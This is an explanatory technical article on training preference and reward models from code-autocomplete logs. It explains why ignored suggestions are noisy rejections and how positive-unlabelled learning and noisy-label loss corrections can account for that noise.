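# Learning preference models from implicit user feedback: how training can treat an ignored autocomplete suggestion as a noisy rejection

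## What happens when a user ignores a suggestion

Autocomplete systems suggest the next piece of text while a person types. In programming editors this is called code completion, and GitHub Copilot is a widely used example. A typical exchange lasts a second or two. For example, a programmer writes the first line of a function that averages a list of numbers, then pauses. The editor shows a suggested second line in grey, which the programmer could insert by pressing Tab. The programmer types something else instead, the grey text disappears, and the system logs a rejection.

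Companies use logs of how programmers respond to suggestions to train models of what programmers like, so an ignored suggestion may later count as evidence that the programmer did not like it. This evidence is weak because a rejection may not be deliberate. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) says that a Copilot user triggers a rejection simply "by continuing to type". This is a silent rejection, since the user neither accepts the suggestion nor dismisses it. An explicit rejection is a deliberate act against the suggestion, such as pressing Escape or deleting text just inserted.

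### What a silent rejection can hide

Some systems treat an ignored suggestion as a rejection. The system in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) marks a suggestion as rejected when the developer requests another one without accepting it, or does nothing for 30 seconds, on the assumption that bypassing a suggestion implies irrelevance or dissatisfaction. That will often be correct, since the suggestion may call a function that does not exist or do something the programmer doesn't want. But the system also records a rejection after quite different events.

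A programmer who ignores a suggestion may not have read it. In *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), 21 programmers completed short tasks with Copilot, then watched recordings of their sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each point. They accepted 80% of suggestions while checking the suggestion on screen, 7% while writing new code, and 11% while writing a prompt (here, a comment or fragment of code meant to draw out a particular suggestion). Programmers commonly kept writing through a run of suggestions without stopping to check any of them. The gap between 80% and 7% probably overstates the effect of inattention, because participants were instructed to choose "writing" for any stretch in which they first looked at a suggestion and then typed, so the 7% figure includes some suggestions that they read and rejected.

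Users can reject a suggestion because it appears at a bad time, even when its content is fine. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) gave a coding assistant to nine regular users and varied the delay before suggestions appeared. With no delay, the users accepted 267 of 5,460 suggestions, or 4.9%. With a fixed delay between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds, they accepted 189 of 1,225, or 15.4%. The researchers also counted "blind rejections", which came within 0.3 seconds, before anyone could have read the text. These fell from 8.7% of rejections to 1.3%.

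Removing all 453 blind rejections from the first phase raises acceptance only to 5.3%, though, so they explain little of the improvement. Waiting before making a suggestion affects its chance of being read, but it also gives the model more of the line to work from and selects moments when the programmer has stopped and may want help. The phases also ran one after another, so habit could have played some part. In an earlier version of the system, some suggestions arrived after the developer had resumed typing, and these inflated the count of rejections.

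Programmers also sometimes accept a suggestion by typing it out instead of pressing Tab. *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want* (2023) describes novices who typed out Copilot's text, often character for character, and calls this the "slow accept". Beginners may do this because they are uneasy about inserting large amounts of code they did not write. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a completion tool that detects slow accepts and tried it in a first-year programming course. During one exercise, 34 of 55 students slow-accepted at least one suggestion, but students averaged only 1.3 slow accepts each, compared with 36.3 ignored suggestions. Some tools would not log a slow accept as a rejection. For example, the Copilot version in the 2022 study registered a rejection only when the programmer's new typing differed from the suggestion.

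Finally, a suggestion can help the user without entering the file. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi, 2024) gives the example of a rejected completion that has the wrong arguments but supplies a function name the programmer couldn't quite recall. *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), a study of 14 people writing film reviews, found that participants also drew ideas and wording from phrases they did not accept.

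It is hard to measure how often users ignore a suggestion they want. The direct method would be to ask them as the suggestion appears, but the question would draw their attention to it.

### From a log entry to a trained model

The grey text comes from a language model, a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). It writes by predicting one token after another. The editor sends the model the code near the cursor and displays the model's continuation.

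A second model can learn to judge these continuations. Its training examples each consist of a suggestion with the code around it, written x, and a label y, the answer the model should learn to give. In the simplest arrangement y is 1 if the user accepted the suggestion and 0 if the log shows a rejection. The model produces a score s between 0 and 1. A loss function converts the mismatch between score and label into a penalty, and training adjusts the model in small steps so that the average penalty falls. For yes-or-no labels the standard choice is binary cross-entropy:

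$$\text{loss}(s, y) = -\,y \log s \;-\; (1-y)\log(1-s)$$

Only the first term counts when y is 1, and only the second when y is 0. The penalty grows steeply as the score moves away from the label. For a label of 0, the penalty (using natural logarithms) is 0.11 at a score of 0.1, 0.69 at 0.5, and 2.30 at 0.9. This makes false rejections troublesome. Suppose a model has correctly learned to score a suggestion at 0.9, but the user didn't see it. The resulting label of 0 carries a penalty more than twenty times as large as that for a rejection the model had scored at 0.1, and training pushes the correct score down.

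A reward model scores outputs by how much people prefer them. Developers commonly use one to train a language model further. The language model writes a suggestion, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring suggestions more likely. *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for code, with positive scores for completions that people rate as good and negative scores for those they rate as bad. Errors in the reward model therefore affect the suggestions. Many reward models learn from people's choices between two outputs for the same input, but a completion log mostly records one suggestion at a time and whether the user accepted it.

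### Why companies want this feedback anyway

Ratings and side-by-side choices are explicit feedback, in which the user states an opinion. With implicit feedback, the opinion has to be inferred from the user's behaviour. Research on recommender systems has long made this distinction. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky pointed out that television viewing records contain no reliable negatives, since a person who did not watch a show may dislike it or may never have heard of it. The positives are also unreliable, because the set may be on while the viewer sleeps. Pressing Tab and typing on are both implicit feedback. Pressing Escape is an explicit rejection, but strictly it is also implicit feedback, because the user does it to clear the screen and not to grade the suggestion.

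Users' responses to suggestions are attractive as training data partly because there are so many of them. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the completion model in the code editor Cursor handles over 400 million requests a day. They contrast training on users' responses with the more usual use of fixed datasets or paid labellers. Even much smaller collections are large by the standards of hand labelling. The 2023 Copilot study used two weeks of logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft, which contained 168,807 displayed suggestions.

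Nobody has to pay for these labels or stop work to provide them. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that explicit feedback requires chatbot users to interrupt their conversations. The labels also come from the product's intended users. Pappu and colleagues observe that some developers prefer short, efficient code while others prefer readable code with comments, and that benchmarks that run the code against tests may miss the difference. A hired grader could judge readability, but would usually not know what the programmer was trying to build.

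Users of JetBrains' programming editors accept 31% of the completions they see, according to *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026), so most of the feedback comes from completions they ignored or rejected. The researchers' training data labels both kinds as negative. When they measure how often completions annoy people, however, they count only deliberate cancellations, which they consider a likelier sign of frustration, and leave out cases where the developer just kept typing.

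### Wanted, noticed, accepted

Reasoning about false rejections requires keeping what users want apart from what they do. Three quantities do this:

- The true preference, q(x), is the probability that the user would want suggestion x if they considered it. Nobody observes it directly.
- The response probability, c(x), is the probability that a user who would want x notices it and accepts it. The statistical literature calls it a propensity.
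- The accept probability, p(x), is the probability that the user accepts x once the system has shown it.

If users never accept suggestions they do not want, an accept requires both a wanted suggestion and a user who acts on it, so

$$p(x) = c(x)\,q(x)$$

A wrong suggestion has a low q(x). Inattention and bad timing lower c(x), as does a habit of retyping suggestions by hand, if the log misses it. A late suggestion is harder to assign to either term, because it may have suited the line half a second ago but be useless now. A half-right suggestion fits worst, because the programmer was glad to see it but did not want it inserted, and a single number for "wanted" can't represent both.

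If a system displays 1,000 suggestions, each with q = 0.4 and c = 0.6, users would want 400 of them. They would notice and accept 60% of those, or 240. If nobody presses Escape, the other 760 are silent rejections.

| | Accepted | Silently rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Not wanted | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Users wanted 160 of the 760 suggestions they silently rejected, so a training set that labels all 760 as 0 is wrong about 21% of them.

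User preference is only partially observed, because the log shows that a user wanted a suggestion when they accept it but does not show whether they wanted one they ignored. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) compares this kind of data to medical records, which list the diseases a patient has been diagnosed with but usually not the ones the patient is free of. If a record does not mention diabetes, the patient may not have the disease or may never have seen a doctor.

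More data of the same kind does not show how many of the ignored suggestions users wanted. The totals of 240 accepted and 760 ignored are consistent with q = 0.8 and c = 0.3, in which case users wanted 560 of the ignored suggestions (74%). They are also consistent with q = 0.24 and c = 1, in which case users wanted none of them. Choosing between these explanations requires either information beyond the totals or an assumption.

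The zero in the table is also an idealisation, since people do accept suggestions they have not checked. Participants in the 2022 Copilot study labelled 61 moments as putting off thought about a suggestion. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. Hutchison and colleagues planted deliberately unsuitable lines among the real suggestions, such as one that decreased a counter when the student needed to increase it. Students who pressed Tab more often also accepted more of the planted lines (a rank correlation of 0.73). Some of that correlation is automatic, because a student who accepts everything must accept the bad lines, but those accepts are still a poor guide to what the student wanted. If users in the worked example carelessly accepted 5% of the 600 unwanted suggestions, the log would contain 270 accepts, of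 which 30 (11%) would be false.

### Predicting acceptance and estimating preference

A model trained on the raw labels with binary cross-entropy learns to estimate p(x). In the worked example, if the model had to give every suggestion the same score, 0.24 would give the lowest average loss, 0.551. The true preference, 0.4, would give an average loss of 0.608, so training penalises the model for predicting it. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) states more generally that a classifier that treats the observed label as the true class learns the probability that an example is labelled, rather than the intended probability that it is positive.

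Let c be the chance that a user reads a suggestion, and q the chance that a user who reads it wants it. If c is the same for every suggestion, acceptance rates rank suggestions in the same order as q, but if c varies, the order can differ. Suppose a one-line completion has q = 0.5 and c = 0.8, and a ten-line function has q = 0.7 and c = 0.4, perhaps because fewer people stop to read ten lines. Users would want the function more often, but they accept it 28% of the time and the single line 40% of the time.

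Acceptance also depends on circumstances unrelated to the suggestion. Mozannar and colleagues used the sessions from the 2022 study to train models to predict whether a programmer would accept a suggestion. The models were 61.9% accurate without the programmer's own label for what they had been doing, and 83.6% accurate with it. Part of that gain is circular, because the label for postponed thought applies by definition to suggestions that the programmer accepted. Still, a programmer busy typing will pass over a line they would have accepted during a pause, so p(x) differs between the two moments even if q(x) does not.

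p(x) is useful for deciding whether an editor should interrupt someone, because a suggestion that nobody will notice wastes computation however good it is. A developer trying to teach a language model what code people want needs q(x). Mozannar and colleagues note that the two are easily confused. It is reasonable to read an accept as a preference for the suggestion over no suggestion, but a reward model built on that basis estimates the accept probability. GitHub encountered this difference with Copilot. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also counts how many of the accepted characters stay in the code.

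## How interaction logs become labels

A completion log is a list of timestamped events, such as the editor showing a suggestion, the user pressing Tab, or the user typing a bracket. An engineer has to decide which combinations of events get a label of 1, which get a 0, and which get no label. Most suggestions are never shown to the user, so the engineer first has to decide how to treat those.

Suppose the programmer averaging a list of numbers has typed `re`, and the suggestion will be `return total / count`. VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025) describes what Microsoft's code editor does next. If the user is typing text that matches the suggestion on display, the editor keeps that suggestion. Otherwise it looks for a stored suggestion that fits, and then for a request still running from the previous keystroke. It sends a new request only if all of these fail. One request can therefore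 serve several keystrokes, so the number of requests may differ from the number of suggestions.

A programmer may type something that makes a completion useless before the model returns it. De Moor and colleagues report that only 31% of the completions generated in JetBrains' editors appear on screen. Users accept 31% of those, or about 10% of all generated completions. The completions that never appeared should get no label, because counting them as rejections would train the model to predict that users dislike whatever arrives late.

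*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) starts counting even earlier, at each "opportunity", a point in the code where simple rules indicate that a completion might be appropriate. Over four weeks, the average Copilot user in the sample of 2,047 had 13,085 opportunities, saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504.

### What each ending could mean

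Microsoft's published programming interface for VS Code lets the editor report to an extension whether the user accepted, rejected or ignored one of its displayed suggestions. Accepting and rejecting each require an explicit user action. For an ignored suggestion, the report also states whether what the user typed conflicted with it and can identify the suggestion that replaced it. For a partial accept, a separate report states how many characters the user has accepted so far and whether they were accepting by the word or by the line.

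| What happened | Possible label | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|
| The user pressed Tab | 1 | The user had not checked the text and soon deletes it |
| The user took part of it | 1, or the share taken | The user wanted the rest too, but stopped to check |
| The user pressed Escape | 0 | The text was fine but in the way |
| The user typed the same characters | 1 | A very short suggestion matched by chance |
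| The user typed something else | 0, or unknown | The user never read it |
| Another suggestion replaced it | Unknown | Some real rejections drop out of the data |

A single label can misrepresent a partly accepted suggestion. If a programmer takes only the first line of a three-line suggestion, labeling the suggestion 1 counts the other two lines as accepted. Labeling it one third counts those two lines as disliked, though the programmer may not have reached them. A more cautious rule would count the first line as a positive example and the rest as unknown.

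When a user types out a suggestion in full instead of pressing the accept key, the suggestion would presumably be logged as ignored, even though the user didn't disagree with it, because the interface has no separate outcome for this case. Engineers have to look for these cases to recover them. Hutchison and colleagues did so in their programming course and counted them as accepts.

The researchers also had to classify suggestions that students accepted and then immediately changed. The average student accepted 17.1 suggestions with Tab and left them unchanged, accepted and edited another 17.7, and accepted and deleted 0.6. They counted the last two groups as rejections. Together with the 1.3 typed-through and 36.3 ignored suggestions, this gives an acceptance rate of 25%. Counting every press of Tab as an accept would have given 50%.

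### Choosing a time window

Labeling a log requires a rule for when an unanswered suggestion counts as a failure. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* uses a 30-second limit. A shorter limit produces labels sooner but records a rejection when a slow reader is still considering the suggestion. A longer limit gives unrelated events, such as a phone call or a switch to another file, more time to affect the label.

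The right time limit depends on who is typing. In Hutchison and colleagues' course, students took an average of 12.2 seconds to do anything after a suggestion appeared, and one student averaged 39.1 seconds. A 30-second limit would have labelled many of that student's suggestions before the student had acted. Students may have spent some of that time looking at the assignment instead of reading the suggestion.

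A lower limit on exposure time can also help keep blind rejections out of the training data. Al Awad and colleagues describe these as immediate dismissals of a suggestion nobody has read. The limit removes only the most obvious cases, because a programmer can keep typing for five seconds without looking at a suggestion, and the log will still record a five-second exposure.

### Several suggestions in one burst of typing

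While a programmer types `return total / count`, the editor might suggest `return None`, then `return total`, then `return total / len(values)`, and finally `return total / count`, which the programmer accepts. The simplest rule labels each suggestion separately and records three rejections and one acceptance. But only `return None` was clearly wrong. The programmer typed `return total` as suggested before continuing, and might have been content with `return total / len(values)`.

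One alternative is to keep only the last suggestion in each burst. This avoids the false rejections but discards `return None`, which was a useful negative example. It also skews the training data toward suggestions that appeared when the line was nearly finished. Another alternative is to label every suggestion in the burst by how well it matches the programmer's final line. An engineer can also divide the weight of one example among the four, so that a fast typist who triggers many suggestions doesn't dominate the training data. All of these rules require knowing which suggestions belong together, and Microsoft's record of which suggestion replaced which makes that easier.

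Suggestions shown in quick succession seem to be accepted less often. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions usually came after longer gaps between triggers, and proposed that a longer pause gives developers time to consider the code. The longer gaps may instead coincide with moments when developers wanted help.

Bursts can also distort a finished model's test results. If one suggestion from a burst is in the training data and a near-copy is in the test data, the model can score well by memorizing the burst. De Moor and colleagues at JetBrains ruled this out for one of their datasets by using different users for training and testing.

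### Matching what the user typed next

A programmer who ignores a suggestion may go on to write almost the same thing. To detect this, the system needs a record of the code from shortly after the suggestion appeared. In *copilot internals*, thakkarparth007 reverse-engineered an early version of the Copilot extension and found that it recorded the code around the cursor 30 seconds after each accept or rejection. The author suspected that these snapshots served as training data, but thought 30 seconds was a short time for code to settle.

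The usual way to compare two pieces of text is by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. If the suggestion was `return total / count` and the programmer wrote `return total / n`, the distance is four deletions, or 20% of the suggestion's 20 characters. An engineer might relabel a rejected suggestion as wanted if this percentage is below 33%.

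This rule also mislabels some suggestions. Changing `count--` to `count++` alters two of seven characters, or 29%, so the two count as a match even though one decreases the counter and the other increases it. If the suggestion is `return total / count` and the programmer types `return sum(values) / len(values)`, the match is poor, yet the programmer might have accepted the suggestion after reading it. A close match is fairly good evidence of a false rejection, much stronger than the evidence a poor match gives of a true one.

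Matching also requires access to the user's code. The *Pre-Filtering* telemetry contains no code, only measures such as the length of the suggestion and the time to accept or reject it. That protects developers' privacy, but nobody can later search such a log for suggestions that developers ignored and then wrote themselves.

### Is Escape stronger evidence than silence?

The most common reason to doubt a rejection is that the user may not have noticed the suggestion, but a user who presses Escape usually has. An engineer might therefore label an Escape as 0 with full weight and treat continued typing as a weaker negative or as unknown. De Moor and colleagues make a similar distinction when they measure annoyance, although their cancellations include mouse clicks and cursor movements as well as Escape. A programmer may click on another line for reasons unrelated to the suggestion.

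Programmers who use Vim-style keyboard controls also press Escape constantly to switch from typing to issuing commands. Even someone who presses it to dismiss a suggestion may only want to see what the grey text was covering. Explicit rejections are rarer than ignored suggestions, so a model trained on them alone would learn mostly from the people and situations that produce them.

Asking the user would settle some of these cases. Microsoft's *NES Expected Edit Capture Feature* documents an optional Copilot tool that asks about rejected "next edit suggestions", which propose a change somewhere in the file. After the user rejects a suggestion by pressing Escape or continuing to type, the tool lets them enter the edit they expected. If they save without entering anything, it records that no edit was expected and the rejection was correct. If they enter the same edit that Copilot had proposed,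 the rejection was presumably a mistake. These labels are much better than those a log can provide, but they come only from people who turn the feature on and are willing to stop and answer. The tool also handles one rejection at a time and skips others that follow quickly, so it misses most rejections in a burst.

### What the programmer was doing

All these rules are attempts to infer the programmer's attention from keystrokes. Mozannar and colleagues measured it more directly in the 2022 Copilot study. Each of the 21 programmers had up to 20 minutes for a task, such as writing tests or analysing a dataset. They then reviewed their recordings, which were split into segments at each logged event, and labelled each segment by choosing from 12 descriptions, such as checking a suggestion, writing new code or looking up documentation. They labelled 3,137 segments, covering 1,096 suggestions.

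The gap between 80% acceptance while checking and 7% while writing partly reflects the labelling rules. It is fairer to compare suggestions by what programmers were doing just before each one appeared, because the suggestion could not yet have affected that activity. The differences are then smaller but still large enough to matter. Programmers accepted 56% of suggestions that arrived after they had been checking an earlier suggestion, 31% after writing new code and 22% after writing a prompt.

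These descriptions raised the accuracy of predicting acceptance from 61.9% to 83.6%. Participants rejected 66% of the suggestions they saw, so always predicting rejection would have been about 66% accurate. The model without the descriptions scored lower than that, so by that comparison it had learned little of use.

A study of 21 people can show that logs omit something important, but it is too small to give reliable figures for correcting them. Individual acceptance rates ranged from 14.3% to 60.7%, and the researchers considered the sample too small to determine whether programming experience affected behaviour. Some activities were too rare to give meaningful rates. The acceptance rate for writing documentation was 40% with a standard error of 22 percentage points, which implies only about five suggestions. Nineteen participants used Python and eleven had never used Copilot, so people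 doing their daily work in a familiar tool may well behave differently.

A working editor also can't have users narrate their sessions, so it would have to infer the activity from telemetry. The researchers tried this but did not have enough labelled data for an accurate model.

### Checking whether accepted text survives

Retention is the amount of an accepted suggestion that remains in the file after a set time. Ziegler and colleagues checked Copilot suggestions 30 seconds, two minutes, five minutes and ten minutes after acceptance. They counted a suggestion as unchanged if the text was identical, and as mostly unchanged if the Levenshtein distance was below 33%. The averages across users were:

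| Time after acceptance | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 80% |
| 5 minutes | 51% | 77% |
| 10 minutes | 46% | 76% |

The choice of measure makes a large difference. After ten minutes, more than half of accepted suggestions had changed in some way, but only about a quarter had changed substantially or been deleted. The Copilot extension that thakkarparth007 examined used the same four intervals plus one at 15 seconds, and a looser test that counted a suggestion as still present if fewer than half its words had changed.

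Checking whether accepted code stays in the file can reveal false accepts, because a programmer who accepts a suggestion and deletes it ten seconds later probably did not want it. Mozannar and colleagues recommend a measure of this kind because people often accept first and check afterwards. When participants put off thinking about a suggestion, they spent an average of 3.25 seconds checking it before accepting it, and 15.21 seconds in total including later checks. A label assigned when the user presses Tab can therefore record an acceptance before the user has decided whether to keep the suggestion. Comparing rejected suggestions with later code also reveals false rejections, where the user went on to type the suggested code.

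The best interval is uncertain. After 30 seconds the programmer may still be reading, and after ten minutes they may have deleted good code because the plan changed. Editing a suggestion also doesn't imply that it was bad. When Ziegler and colleagues surveyed the same users about their productivity, the acceptance rate had the highest correlation with perceived productivity, at 0.24, while the share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes had a correlation of about zero. The researchers had expected retention to be the better predictor. They suggest that a rough template can be more useful than a perfect but obvious line.

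That result is a reason not to treat edited suggestions as failures, but it doesn't show that retention is a bad label. The survey compared people, while a training label has to compare suggestions. Someone who feels productive may edit a lot and still prefer the suggestions they keep to the ones they delete.

Labels based on retention can also be wrong, because a mistake that nobody notices stays in the file and counts as a success. Doing nothing counts against a suggestion before the user presses Tab to accept it, but in its favour afterwards.

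### When silence means approval

Some interfaces insert text without waiting for the user to press Tab. In *X2T*, Gao, Reddy and colleagues (2022) built one for people who cannot use a keyboard. In their main experiment, 12 participants looked at one of eight words on a screen while a webcam recorded their eyes. The interface predicted the word and typed it. The prediction was labeled 0 if the participant then pressed backspace and 1 otherwise.

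A neural network learned to predict these labels with a binary cross-entropy loss, which a completion model might also use. The interface multiplied the network's predictions by those of an ordinary gaze tracker. For example, suppose the gaze tracker gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "car" 0.4, but the network predicts a 0.2 chance that "cat" is right and a 0.9 chance that "car" is. The products are 0.12 and 0.36, so the interface types "car" three times out of four.

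The method depends on users deleting wrong words and leaving correct ones alone. The researchers could test this because they had told participants which words to select, and participants behaved this way in 98.6% of interactions. The trained interface was more accurate than the gaze tracker alone for 10 of the 12 participants. The gaze tracker became less accurate during the session, possibly because of changes in lighting and head position, while the trained interface adapted.

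Silence is informative in X2T because a wrong word stays in the sentence until the user removes it, whereas an unwanted grey autocomplete suggestion disappears as soon as the user types something else. Treating silence as a label produces false accepts in X2T but false rejections in autocomplete. The 98.6% figure comes from an experiment in which people copied set sentences, and someone writing a quick message might leave more mistakes uncorrected.

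An ignored suggestion can mean different things even within one editor. If a programmer uses a keyboard shortcut to request a suggestion and then ignores it, they were probably looking at the screen, so ignoring it is stronger evidence than usual that they didn't want the text. The request is also evidence that it was a good time to offer help, so in the smart-invocation study, de Moor and colleagues treated every manual request as a positive example of when to offer it, whether or not the programmer accepted the result.

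## Correcting the loss when the rate of false rejections is constant

Some of the suggestions labeled zero are ones the user wanted, but the engineer doesn't know which. Training can still allow for these wrong labels if the engineer knows how common they are. The simplest methods assume that c, the probability that a user notices and accepts a wanted suggestion, is the same for every suggestion, whether it is a closing bracket or a ten-line function.

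Under this assumption, the only errors in the log are wanted suggestions labeled 0. A wanted suggestion gets a label of 1 with probability c and 0 otherwise, while an unwanted suggestion always gets a 0. The accepted suggestions are therefore a random sample of the wanted ones. In the worked example, where c is 0.6, the sample is 240 of the 400 wanted suggestions.

Researchers in positive-unlabelled learning, which trains classifiers from known positives and examples of unknown class, call this assumption "selected completely at random". Bekker and Davis write that most methods in the field rely on it, and that it is popular because it lets people use ordinary classifiers with small changes. It is doubtful for code completion, since people probably read short suggestions more often than long ones. Where the assumption does hold, using it helps. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random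 Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* compared a method that relies on it with a more complex one that lets the response probability vary between examples. The simpler method was more accurate on most datasets and trained much faster.

Without a correction, binary cross-entropy trains the model to predict p, the share of users who accept a suggestion, instead of q, the share who want it. This is because the average loss, −p log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s), is lowest when the score s equals p. If users accept only 60% of the suggestions they want (c = 0.6), a suggestion that every user wants would score only 0.6. A threshold of 0.5, meant to select suggestions that most users want, would then pass only those that more than 83% of users want.

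### Dividing the score by c

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, proposed the most direct remedy. Since p = cq, the engineer can train a model on the raw labels and divide its scores by c:

$$q(x)=\frac{p(x)}{c}$$

In the example, 0.24 divided by 0.6 gives 0.4, the true preference. A cut-off of 0.5 on q is the same as a cut-off of 0.3 on p. A real model will sometimes give a score above c, though a perfect one never would. A score of 0.66 would become 1.1, which is not a probability, so the engineer has to cap the result at 1.

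Elkan and Noto also describe a method that changes the training data. It replaces each silent rejection with two copies, one labelled 1 with weight w and the other labelled 0 with weight 1 − w. The weight is the probability that the user wanted the suggestion, given that they did not accept it:

$$w(x)=\frac{1-c}{c}\cdot\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}$$

In the example, w is 0.21, which matches the share of wanted suggestions among the silent rejections (160 of 760). The accepts contribute 240 positives, and the fractional copies add another 160. However, the engineer must train twice, because the formula needs an estimate of p before the weighted training can begin.

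The researchers tested both methods on a protein database. They had 2,453 records from a specialised collection and 4,906 others, 348 of which they had identified by hand as belonging in the collection too. A classifier trained on the true labels was 96.0% accurate. With the incomplete labels, dividing by c gave 95.0% and training on weighted copies gave 95.7%. This was an easy case, because 88% of the true positives already had labels. If an editor's users accept only 60% of the suggestions they want, the correction has to recover the other 40%.

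### Putting the correction into the loss

In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues correct the loss function. They look for penalties that, averaged over the label errors, equal the penalty the model would receive for the true label.

Write L₁(s) = −log s for the ordinary positive loss and L₀(s) = −log(1 − s) for the ordinary negative loss. Let A(s) be the new penalty for an accept and R(s) the new penalty for a silent rejection. Users always silently reject an unwanted suggestion, so R has to equal the negative loss. They accept a wanted suggestion with probability c and silently reject it otherwise, so the average of the two penalties has to equal the positive loss:

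$$R(s)=L_0(s)$$

$$c\,A(s)+(1-c)\,R(s)=L_1(s)$$

Solving for A gives

$$A(s)=\frac{1}{c}\,L_1(s)-\frac{1-c}{c}\,L_0(s)$$

With c = 0.6, each accept counts as 1.67 positives and minus 0.67 negatives. Each silent rejection still counts as one full negative. Over the 1,000 suggestions, the weights add up as follows:

| | Weight on positive loss | Weight on negative loss |
|---|---|---|
| 240 accepts | 400 | −160 |
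| 760 silent rejections | 0 | 760 |
| Total | 400 | 600 |

These are the totals that the true labels would have given. The log records 160 suggestions that users wanted as rejections, so the uncorrected loss treats each of them as a negative. The negative weight on the accepts cancels the resulting error in the total, without the training program having to identify those 160 suggestions.

The general formula in *Learning with Noisy Labels* allows errors in both directions, so it can also handle careless accepts. If users accept 5% of the 600 unwanted suggestions, the log contains 270 accepts and 730 silent rejections. Each accept then counts as 1.73 positives and −0.73 negatives, and each silent rejection counts as 1.09 negatives and −0.09 positives. The totals are again 400 positives and 600 negatives.

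The correction removes the bias but increases random error, because it uses a few accepts to represent many missing ones. Natarajan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the trained model's error. In the one-sided case, the main term of that limit is (2 − c)/c times as large as with clean labels, which is 2.3 times at c = 0.6 and 5.7 times at c = 0.3. For simple models, this term is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so getting the same guarantee as with clean labels would take about 5 times as much data at c = 0.6 and 32 times as much at c = 0.3. Actual errors may be well below the limit.

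Their experiments also show that the method fails when the labels are too noisy for the amount of data. On 270 heart-disease records, the corrected loss gave 84% accuracy after the researchers flipped 30% of the positive labels and 10% of the negative ones. When they flipped 40% of both, accuracy fell to 57%, about the same as always guessing the larger class. At those rates, the correction divides by 0.2, as a one-sided correction would if users accepted only a fifth of the suggestions they wanted.

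### Which suggestions count as unlabelled

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) presents and then improves on a closely related loss, which du Plessis and co-workers derived from a different starting point. Let π be the share of shown suggestions that users want, here 0.4. With true labels, the average loss would be π times the average positive loss on wanted suggestions, plus (1 − π) times the average negative loss on unwanted ones.

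The accepts are a fair sample of wanted suggestions, so they can supply the first part. No sample of unwanted suggestions exists, but subtraction can supply the second part. The engineer averages the negative loss over all suggestions, then takes away the portion that comes from wanted ones:

$$\text{risk}=\pi\,\operatorname{mean}_{\text{accepted}}(L_1)+\Big[\operatorname{mean}_{\text{all shown}}(L_0)-\pi\,\operatorname{mean}_{\text{accepted}}(L_0)\Big]$$

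"Risk" is the statistical term for average loss. For 1,000 suggestions, the formula gives 400 positive losses and 1,000 − 400 = 600 negative ones. If the engineer calculates π by dividing the acceptance rate by c, the formula is algebraically the same as the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues. This form is useful because the square brackets isolate a quantity whose true value can't be negative, which matters for the overfitting problem below.

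The average in the brackets has to run over all shown suggestions, including the accepted ones, even though only the silent rejections lack a reliable label. Users have already accepted many of the wanted suggestions, so only 21% of the silent rejections are wanted, compared with 40% of everything shown. If the average covers only the silent rejections, subtracting a 40% share takes away too much. Per 1,000 suggestions, the negative loss on wanted suggestions then gets a weight of about −190 instead of canceling to zero, and the weight on unwanted suggestions rises from 600 to about 790.

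This mistake is easy to make because the original method was designed for two separate samples, one of known positives and one drawn from the whole population. A completion log is a single sample, which users have divided by accepting some of the suggestions. In *Single-sample Versus Case-control Sampling Scheme for Positive Unlabeled Data*, Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk (2023) found many examples of researchers applying the two-sample formula to single-sample data, an error that can be fixed by changing one line of code.

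They compared the two versions on 18 datasets, using the non-negative form of the loss described below. When 90% of the positives in a handwritten-digit task had labels, the wrong version was 67.8% accurate and the right one 99.2%. When only 10% had labels, the wrong version was slightly more accurate, at 95.2% compared with 93.7%, because removing so few labelled examples hardly changes the rest of the sample. The difference was generally large once at least half of the positives had labels, as they do in the worked example.

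Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, identified the same problem while comparing 17 methods. They correct it by adding the labelled positives back to the unlabelled examples when computing the second average. On one image-classification task, this raised the accuracy of training with the basic risk from 80.2% to 85.9%. No method was best on every dataset, and some of the early, simple ones were still competitive.

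### Why a flexible network overfits

The negative weight on accepts works on average, but a neural network can exploit it. With c = 0.6, the penalty for an accept is 0.69 at a score of 0.5, −1.36 at 0.9 and −4.60 at 0.999, and it keeps falling without limit as the score approaches 1. Silent rejections offset this when the model has learned general patterns, because a model that scores wanted suggestions highly also gives high scores to the ones users silently rejected, and each of those adds a large penalty.

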